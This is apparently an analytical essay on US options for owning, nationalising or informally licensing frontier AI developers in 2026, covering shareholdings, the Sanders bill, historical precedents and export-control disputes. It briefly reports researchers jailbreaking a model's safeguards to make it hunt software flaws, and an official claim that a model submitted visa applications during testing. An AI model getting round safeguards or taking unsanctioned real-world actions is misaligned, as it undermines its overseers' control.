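At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director, though it owns only 26% of the company, according to Forkast's *The 5% Gambit*. Microsoft owns about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest. These figures match OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and later fundraising has probably changed them a little. A government could buy out everyone except the Foundation, own about three-quarters of OpenAI and still be unable to appoint a director. For the government to gain control, the Foundation would have to give up its powers, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who negotiated over those powers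 in 2025, would probably want a say. One of the Foundation's committees can already halt a model's release on safety grounds, which is the main power a government would want from a golden share.

Anthropic divides power between its founders' share and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The Trust could at first elect one director out of five, and its power grew in stages, as *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) set out in advance. It is a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people, so it has no beneficiary for a government to buy out.

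This structure makes a hostile purchase nearly impossible, but a friendly one might be quick. The founders and the Trust's directors could probably approve a sale that ordinary shareholders opposed. There are seven founders, and the Trust currently has four members, so a government would mainly have to persuade eleven people.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two rules for the founders' share that could help a patient buyer. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. A government with most of the ordinary shares would win any vote on which the founders were split this way, and after they left it could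 elect every director the Trust doesn't choose. But by then it would have lost the people who built the company, and the Trust would still choose most of the board.

Large corporate shareholders also complicate a purchase. Amazon and Google hold non-voting Anthropic stock, which turns into ordinary voting stock if they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. A government could therefore get a large block of votes from two sellers, but ordinary shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing and has conditionally agreed to provide another $10 billion. The chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares, supplies equipment and offers loans to pay for it. A new owner would need this funding and equipment to keep coming. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, so a government that bought OpenAI would not be the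 only holder of its technology.

Google DeepMind has no shares of its own to sell. A government could buy shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, but the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold special shares with just over half the votes. Alphabet could instead sell DeepMind. DeepMind would then need a long-term contract to use Google's chips and data centres, and Google would need a similar contract to keep using the Gemini models in its products. The same problem applies to xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

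### The 2026 talks

Apart from Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a compulsory 50% stake, the American proposals of 2026 have been for small holdings that would share AI's wealth with the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been raising the idea with the administration since early 2025. On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The next day, Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed.

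Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are tax-advantaged investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Semafor reported in June that executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly, and that Anthropic had mentioned both wealth funds and personal capital accounts in a policy framework. New export controls on Anthropic's models then made a friendly meeting with the industry less likely.

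On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government a 5% stake in the company, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public fund loosely modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a dividend. Other developers would give similar stakes under the plan, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

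Anthropic's position on a government stake is less clear than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* attributes the denial to one unnamed source who spoke to Reuters. The company declined to comment, so it has neither offered a stake nor publicly refused one. It has since put about 5% of its stock, in non-voting shares, into its own Public Benefit Fund, the same percentage OpenAI discussed giving to the US government.

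In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the developers. When TIME asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

Since then the trend has been towards private gifts. In November SpaceX (2026) promised one newly issued share to every active Trump Account, and Musk said he would match it. SpaceX's other shareholders bear part of the cost because the new shares dilute theirs, and Musk's half must wait until he is free to sell in June 2027, according to Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*. Bessent then said an Anthropic founder would also make a large gift to the accounts, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026). By early December neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a government stake, so Bessent's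 design, which gives the state no power over a developer, seems to be prevailing by default.

### Regulating a company the government owns

OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. If the government took the 5%, it would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a release, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). It might go easy on a company it partly owned, or be hard on that company's rivals. Harrell asks whether the government would favour its own firms over competitors with better technology.

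One reply is that the government already has a larger interest in a developer's profits through the 21% federal corporation tax. If a delayed release cost OpenAI $10 billion in taxable profit, the Treasury would lose $2.1 billion in tax whether or not it owned shares. A 5% stake would add a loss of about $0.4 billion. On this arithmetic, a small stake hardly changes the government's incentives.

The reply is right about the Treasury's finances but omits two points. Tax applies to every developer, so it gives the government no reason to favour one, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would. Equal stakes in all the large developers would reduce that problem, though the government would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers. Politicians also care about gains they can point to. Trump cites the profit on Intel in interviews, and a president who did the same with OpenAI would find it embarrassing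 to explain why his own officials had caused the shares to fall.

In early 2010, while the US Treasury owned most of General Motors, federal safety regulators pressed its rival Toyota over cars that accelerated unexpectedly, and fined it $16.4 million. Critics accused the government of helping its own carmaker. The regulators had good grounds, and in 2014 Toyota paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public about the defects. A government with shares in OpenAI would face the same suspicion the first time it restricted an Anthropic model, even if the decision was sound.

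A state that owns a developer can give the job of regulating it to a separate body. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority runs nuclear reactors, and the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects them and has fined it. Congress created the commission in 1974 so that one agency would not both promote and regulate nuclear power. For a passive stake, a separate fund with non-voting shares in every large developer would probably provide enough separation.

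If the US government bought a controlling stake in an AI developer, an independent regulator would need to oversee the company, and the United States doesn't have one for AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has negotiated government stakes in mineral companies, and Trump also put him in charge of the export controls on Anthropic's models. Under these arrangements, the same cabinet secretary could be responsible for both the developer's share price and its safety. Congress would have to authorise a purchase of that size, and could make an independent regulator a condition of the funding.

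## Nationalising developers by law

Congress could pass a statute transferring a developer's shares or property to the state, even if its founders, trustees and large shareholders refused to sell. The statute could also override the special voting rights that make OpenAI and Anthropic so hard to buy. Americans who want compulsory public ownership argue either that the public should share AI's profits or that the technology is too dangerous for private owners. A government can share the profits without running the company, but it would need control to address the danger.

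### The Sanders bill

The main proposal for sharing the wealth is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. It would give the government half of each AI company through a one-time tax paid in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100 to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but their stake in the company would halve without compensation. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%.

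Sanders's bill would cover many more companies than the largest AI companies, which his office describes as its targets in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. That includes Nvidia and seems to include a maker of self-driving tractors. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, whereas AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

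The shares would go into a fund under a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors as it could to each company's board. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

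This would come close to giving the government control. Companies would have to issue the new shares proportionally across every class, so the government would also get half of any special founders' shares. With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder proposal but could not outvote a united opposition. It would usually win, though, because many small shareholders never vote. OpenAI might be an exception, because the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors may not depend on its shareholding.

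Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. It is unclear where the cash would come from, because the fund would hold shares and the bill does not require it to sell any. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in all, because their private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts total AI investment in the United States this year at close to $600 billion.

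The bill would also make it expensive for developers to raise money by selling shares. Whenever a company issued more shares, including to its own employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. If a developer raised $10 billion from new investors at a fair price, the government's half would become $5 billion more valuable, at the expense of the existing private shareholders. Developers would probably borrow more and grow more slowly.

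Sanders argues that the public has a claim because the companies' models learn from "the collective knowledge of humanity". *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues similarly that the public built AI and should own it. The companies did train their models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. But much of the same writing was available to companies that tried and failed to reach the frontier, so it cannot account for all of the value, and the argument gives no reason why the public's share should be half. Many of the writers are not American and would get nothing. Chipmakers would also have to give up half their shares, though they copied no books.

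A better argument for public shares is that they would act as insurance. If AI takes people's jobs, profits will rise as wages fall, and a public that owns shares will recover some of the lost income. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) adds that executives who predict mass job losses can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. The insurance argument justifies including the chipmakers, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the training data. It doesn't justify votes and board seats, because non-voting shares would pay the same dividends.

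Sanders wants the votes because he thinks the public must be able to slow AI down, but his bill might prevent that. It forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates their "competitive conduct". Making OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slow down at the same time seems to count as such coordination. The commission might therefore have to slow developers one at a time, and the first to slow down would lose customers to the others.

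President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called the proposal a "stupidity tax", as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that the proposal would take property without the payment the Constitution requires. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) objects from the left that AI is a weapon against workers whoever owns it. A public that lived partly on AI dividends would have a new reason to welcome automation. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

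### The argument from danger

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants to take the companies because of what they might do. He published his column in October 2026, and in a longer follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he explained that he wanted the American left to "get comfortable talking about taking industries away from their oligarchs". It is a polemic, but the argument has roughly these steps:

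1. AI could kill enormous numbers of people.
2. The companies' owners are untrustworthy, and outsiders cannot check what they are doing.
3. The companies are helping to write the rules that would restrain them.
4. The public should therefore take the companies, and pay the owners nothing.

Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. These are personal judgements, and Ackerman suspects that some of them are sales pitches. But the argument doesn't depend on a figure as high as 10%, because no regulator would license a power station with a 1% chance of killing everyone.

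His evidence against the owners is mostly about character. OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid", and people who fear AI could cause extinction keep building it. Competition is a more general reason to distrust owners, since a company that slows down alone loses customers. But companies sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos only to selected organisations.

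Ackerman's example of weak rules is a draft bill that Anthropic supports. The bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. He unfairly describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. He has a point that companies should not choose their own thresholds, but stricter regulation could fix that. American companies own nuclear reactors and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, under licences and inspections, but they are not allowed to own nuclear weapons. To justify public ownership, Ackerman would have to show that AI is more like nuclear weapons than reactors.

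Nobody yet knows what a safe frontier model looks like, whereas inspectors do know this for nuclear reactors. This may be the best reason to think governments need to own AI developers rather than just inspect them, but a state owner wouldn't know what a safe model looks like either.

Ackerman's argument also depends on the state being a safer owner than the companies, and this is its weakest part. A state developer has no shareholders and could stop work without going bankrupt. But even a state that owned every domestic developer would face foreign rivals, just as a single national project would. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the United States could not stop "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A government that believed this would make a nationalised developer work as fast as possible.

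Ackerman's choice of law adds to the problem. He objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the national-security state, yet he would nationalise them under the Defense Production Act, which gives its powers to the president. He presumably has a different president in mind, but any powers one president gains pass to the next. Nationalisation would make AI safer only if the law also created a body with the power to stop development and a reason to use it.

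### How a nationalisation statute would work

A law that named the companies it covered would miss any that departing researchers founded later. A computing threshold would cover such a company once it trained a large enough model, but the threshold would need regular changes as training became more efficient. The Sanders bill requires the Treasury to adjust its threshold every year. A workable law would probably name today's developers and let an agency add others.

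Congress would then have to choose between taking shares and taking assets. If the government takes the shares, the company keeps its employment contracts, leases, customers and debts. If it takes the assets, it can choose the weights, code and chips it wants, but it has to renegotiate almost everything else. Taking the shares makes more sense for a developer that rents its computers and depends on its staff. Google DeepMind and xAI are divisions of larger companies, so the law would first have to turn each into a separate company.

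A long debate in Congress would give owners time to copy or delete weights and move people abroad. Congress could reduce this risk by first passing a short law that banned deleting weights or transferring them overseas. The Sanders bill has no such ban and would take effect 90 days after it became law. Britain moved much faster when it nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in February 2008. The government introduced its bill on a Tuesday and owned the bank by Friday.

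A nationalisation law would need to set a valuation date, a valuer, and a form of payment for compensation. The date should come before the takeover is announced, because the share price afterwards would reflect investors' fear of it. An independent tribunal could decide the amount, and the Treasury could pay in bonds. The state would pay least after a crash. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes waiting for a crash, then turning both companies into national laboratories under democratic control. The proposal looked more plausible in August than it does after Anthropic's successful listing in November.

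The law would replace the board on the day of the transfer. It would have to explicitly abolish the powers of Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation to appoint directors, in case those powers survived the transfer of shares. The new directors would probably keep most of the existing executives, because few other people know how to run a frontier developer. The government would then have legal control but depend on the managers whose company it had just taken.

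A US law can transfer an American parent company to the government, and the company would still own its foreign subsidiaries. Foreign courts often accept this. After Spain nationalised the Rumasa group in 1983, the House of Lords in London sided with the Spanish state's managers in a dispute over the Dry Sack sherry brand. Foreign governments may be less helpful. Britain could use its own national-security law to review a change of control at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Congress also could not make the London staff work for the US government.

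Cloud contracts often let a supplier end the contract if the customer changes owner. Congress could remove that right for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all American companies. The state would also take on the developer's financial obligations, including the large share of Anthropic's compute commitments that the company cannot cancel.

Foreign investors would lose their shares like other shareholders, but some could also bring an international claim. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, and Singapore's trade agreement with the United States gives its investors a right to arbitration if the government expropriates them. Investors from countries without such an agreement would have to rely on American courts or their own diplomats. Companies might try to move their legal home abroad before the law passed, but the Sanders bill would still tax many of those that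 did as American companies.

### The railways, 1917–1920

The United States has taken over private businesses more often than its reputation suggests. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (2026) lists meat-packing plants during the Second World War and airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The railways were the largest temporary takeover.

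War traffic had jammed America's railways by late 1917, and the competing companies had failed to clear it. President Wilson took control of most of the network on 28 December, under a 1916 law that allowed him to take over transport in wartime. (President Truman had no such law when he seized the steel mills.) The government ran the railways, but the companies still owned them. Under an act of March 1918, the government paid each company a yearly rent equal to its average annual operating income over the three years to June 1917. It also promised to return the railways within 21 months of peace.

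Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the railways as one system. He kept most of the workforce and appointed federal managers, many of them from the railways. His new Railroad Administration pooled freight cars, cut duplicate passenger trains and ordered standard locomotives. It also raised wages and fares. The traffic moved, but the government lost more than $1 billion. Unions wanted public ownership to continue, but Congress refused, and the companies got their railways back on 1 March 1920.

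A temporary takeover of AI developers could work similarly, with staff keeping their jobs under managers they knew and several developers pooling their chips as the railways pooled freight cars. But a railway only had to run as well as it had the year before, while an AI developer that didn't improve would soon be obsolete. Railway workers also had few other railways to move to, because the government controlled nearly all of them.

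The rent formula would not work for AI either. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was still spending more than it earned, so a rent based on its average income over the previous three years would be zero. Few courts would accept zero as a fair rent for one of the world's most valuable start-ups.

### The atomic monopoly, 1946–1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 brought a whole technology under government control. It created a civilian, five-member Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's plants and laboratories at the start of 1947. Only the government could legally own plutonium, enriched uranium and, except for small research facilities, the plants that made them. The act banned patents on atomic weapons and provided compensation for people who already held such patents. Information about making the weapons or their materials became secret as soon as anyone worked it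 out, even someone who had never worked for the government.

The US Atomic Energy Commission kept the Manhattan Project's system of contractors. In 1954 Congress ended part of the government's nuclear monopoly by letting companies own reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. Nuclear weapons are still a state monopoly.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the precedent closest to Ackerman's argument, because Congress decided that a technology was too dangerous for private ownership. But the government had already paid for and owned almost everything the act covered, so it had hardly any private owners to compensate and no customers to lose. With AI, private companies own nearly everything, and people all over the world use their products.

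The technologies differ too. A government can find and guard the plants that make bomb material more easily than it can find every copy of a model. Secrecy would also be harder to impose on AI, because researchers have published so much of the science. Even with the bomb, secrecy gave the United States only a few years' lead, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

State ownership has kept nuclear weapons out of private hands for eighty years, but it did not slow their development or prevent accidents. The American arsenal grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to more than a thousand in 1953, largely because of the Soviet programme. In 1954 a test at Bikini Atoll was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. For AI, this record supports nationalisation as a protection against private misuse,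 but gives little reason to expect fewer accidents or a slower race.

### What officials considered in 2026

The best-known reporting on the administration's thinking is *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, by Wong and Shroff, published in The Atlantic in the spring. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act and reportedly suggested it would let him force the company to hand over its technology. One person familiar with the discussions told the reporters that talk of using the act increased after Anthropic announced Mythos.

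The reporters had about a dozen conversations with former officials, legal scholars and policy experts. According to a summary by the news site Claw Times, they concluded that a full seizure was "in all likelihood not going to happen", partly because the government would have to pay for companies worth trillions. But Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told them that "some kind of nationalization becomes potentially imperative" if AI displaces much of the workforce and a handful of companies run most of the economy. The article is good evidence that officials discussed compulsion, but not that they planned to take ownership. Trump ruled out nationalisation in October.

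Some members of Congress want nationalisation studied. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and let it demand their weights. The department would also draw up options, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn has similar wording. The Cairo Review describes this language as early contingency planning, which seems right, since requesting options does not commit the government to choosing one.

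OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly wondered whether "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

The Cairo Review identifies four developments that could make the US government more willing to nationalise: a model with widely recognised dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learned about too late, heavy military dependence on private models, or a Chinese breakthrough. Without a severe shock of this kind, it predicts that the government will leave the companies in private hands and increase its control over them in stages, starting with reporting and testing.

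## Controlling developers without owning them

The Cairo Review's prediction of gradually tightening control resembles one that Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke made in 2024. They expected the US government to meet its aims by combining many smaller powers over AI developers, and to take full ownership only as a last resort. They called this soft nationalisation. Since February 2026 the government has used enough of these powers to test the forecast.

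### The forecast

Cheng and Katzke described thirteen groups of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. The groups cover a developer's management, research, customers, computers, security and finances. For example, the government could start by asking a developer who its largest customers are. It could then require identity checks, require its own approval for big contracts, and finally become the only distributor of the most advanced models. In management, the mildest lever is an official adviser and the most severe is government appointment of executives. Cheng and Katzke also count buying shares as a lever.

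They expected officials to avoid a takeover partly because it would end the competition that had put American developers ahead. The industry had also attracted more than $1 trillion of private money, and several developers were part of companies worth more than that, so owners would fight hard. But their main argument was that a government concerned mostly with weapons, hacking and keeping the technology from China could impose controls for those purposes and leave the rest of the business alone.

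Critics replied that this treats AI as an ordinary industry. They argued that a government convinced that superintelligence would decide the balance of power would find the money, change the law, and end up with full or nearly full nationalisation. Cheng and Katzke answered that politicians would probably take two to five years to become that worried, and would try many of the levers in the meantime. This concedes quite a lot, because the levers could then be the early stages of nationalisation rather than a substitute for it.

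The term "soft nationalisation" is also too broad. Banks and drug companies already face audits, incident reporting and inspections, and nobody thinks the government has nationalised them. The term fits better when officials start making decisions that an owner would normally make, such as which products to release and who may buy them. US officials began to do this in June 2026.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

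The Pentagon used Claude on classified systems, and its dispute with Anthropic began when the company wanted their contract to rule out using Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous for the armed forces to use, while invoking the Act implied that they could not do without it.

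Anthropic refused. In March, the Pentagon applied the supply-chain label, and Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with his department (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's senior official for research and engineering, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex".

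The ultimatum won no concession from Anthropic, and the Pentagon lost a supplier because of it. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Pentagon therefore still had access to a frontier model, and every other developer had seen what could happen to a company that refused.

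Two months after the designation, the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get round it and use Anthropic's newer models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

### Early access by agreement

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos and kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. President Trump had repealed President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but after the Mythos announcement his officials began to discuss vetting new models before release.

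They disagreed about how far to go. The Next Web reports that an early draft would have required a 90-day review before any frontier release. Trump rejected that draft on 21 May, worried that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". On 2 June he signed a much weaker order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. Trusted partners are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive a model early so they can repair their own systems. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public might wait considerably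 longer than 30 days, because the partners get the model after the government but before the public.

The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that Trump could not have created a compulsory scheme without an existing statute to support it or a new one from Congress.

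The government already had much of the access the order gave it. Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting models to the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in early May. The order mainly added a role for the NSA and gave the government a say in who else got a model early.

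### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of security partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stricter safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable look for software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

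About a day later, on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

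Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a particular exporter that it needs a licence. Officials had previously sent these letters to stop deals with specific buyers who might be working on weapons of mass destruction. Just Security called the breadth of the June order unprecedented.

Its legal basis was weak. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries such as Russia and China, but he applied the restriction to every foreign national, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It is also doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable, because the user receives answers and never sees the weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that export rules do not cover. It could argue that foreigners might use a model's answers to train a copy (distillation). But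 the department does not treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can work backwards from the program to its source code.

An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Whether access to a model counts as an export is still unsettled.

The public evidence suggests the order was out of proportion to the danger. Anthropic tested eight other models, including older and smaller ones, and all could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws as Fable. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and Rasser warns against presuming its account is correct, but outsiders with access to those models and Amazon's report could check the claim. Officials may have had evidence of a greater danger that they have not published.

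The government got more from lifting the controls than from imposing them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists them, though some continued earlier work:

- Government testers would get expanded early access to important new models and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
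- Anthropic would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and show them its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It would set aside a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks harmless programming requests more often too. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). He presumably meant that it was safe to release, but officials have not published a definition of the phrase.

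### Choosing who may use new models

On 26 June, without waiting for a letter of its own, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Officials cleared a general release on 8 July. Two weeks after using export controls on one company, the government could delay another's flagship product with only a request.

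Officials then extended their influence to the choice of partners. Anthropic had chosen the organisations that could use Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar one called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) says that both lists needed government approval by mid-July. It relies on a CNBC report that cited two unnamed people, and the White House maintains that participation is voluntary. If the report is right, the government could veto partners within seven weeks of Trump's June order, which had made the choice a joint one.

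A veto of this kind matters commercially as well as for security. A bank that gets a model like Mythos two months ahead of its competitors can repair its systems before criminals have a similar model. The officials who approve the list decide which banks get that protection first.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to discuss the voluntary framework for evaluating AI models that Trump had ordered in June. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House does not plan to publish it and that only selected companies know the details. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. They may have to meet standards that only their larger competitors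 have read.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system, meaning that developers need permission in practice although no law requires it. He accepts that no single step created this system. But officials now set the standard that a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it, and the June controls showed what might happen to a company that ignored them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached the same conclusion in June.

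"Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back until officials cleared it. It is less clear how far the system extends. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those reviews may not give officials the power to block a release, and the best test would be whether a developer could release a covered model without asking.

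Two months after the August meeting, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question particularly matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

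### The accord and the threat

In late September the administration seemed to be moving back towards persuasion. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised better internal security, independent safety evaluations and oversight by their boards. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

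A task force called the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to turn the accord into policy. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that he will let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Scott Kupor, the task force's co-chair, argues that outside audits and reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. A listed company that misled its shareholders about a safety audit could face lawsuits, so the promises may have more force than they appear to.

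The friendlier tone lasted about two weeks. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force responded by telling developers to report such incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

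Emil Michael, who is also on the task force, was blunter, vowing to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He also said Anthropic would not be returning to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

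Curi places Michael among the officials who are wary of new regulation because it might slow developers down or reduce competition. His threat can be reconciled with that view, because a threat leaves officials free to decide each case as they like, whereas a regulation would bind them as well as companies. But the threat works only if companies believe that the government would use export controls again despite the controls' doubtful legal basis.

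### Security requirements

Nearly all the measures of 2026 concern what a developer releases. Rules about how a developer protects its technology could give the government influence over the company's daily work. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. They address their proposals to the president, who could act sooner than Congress.

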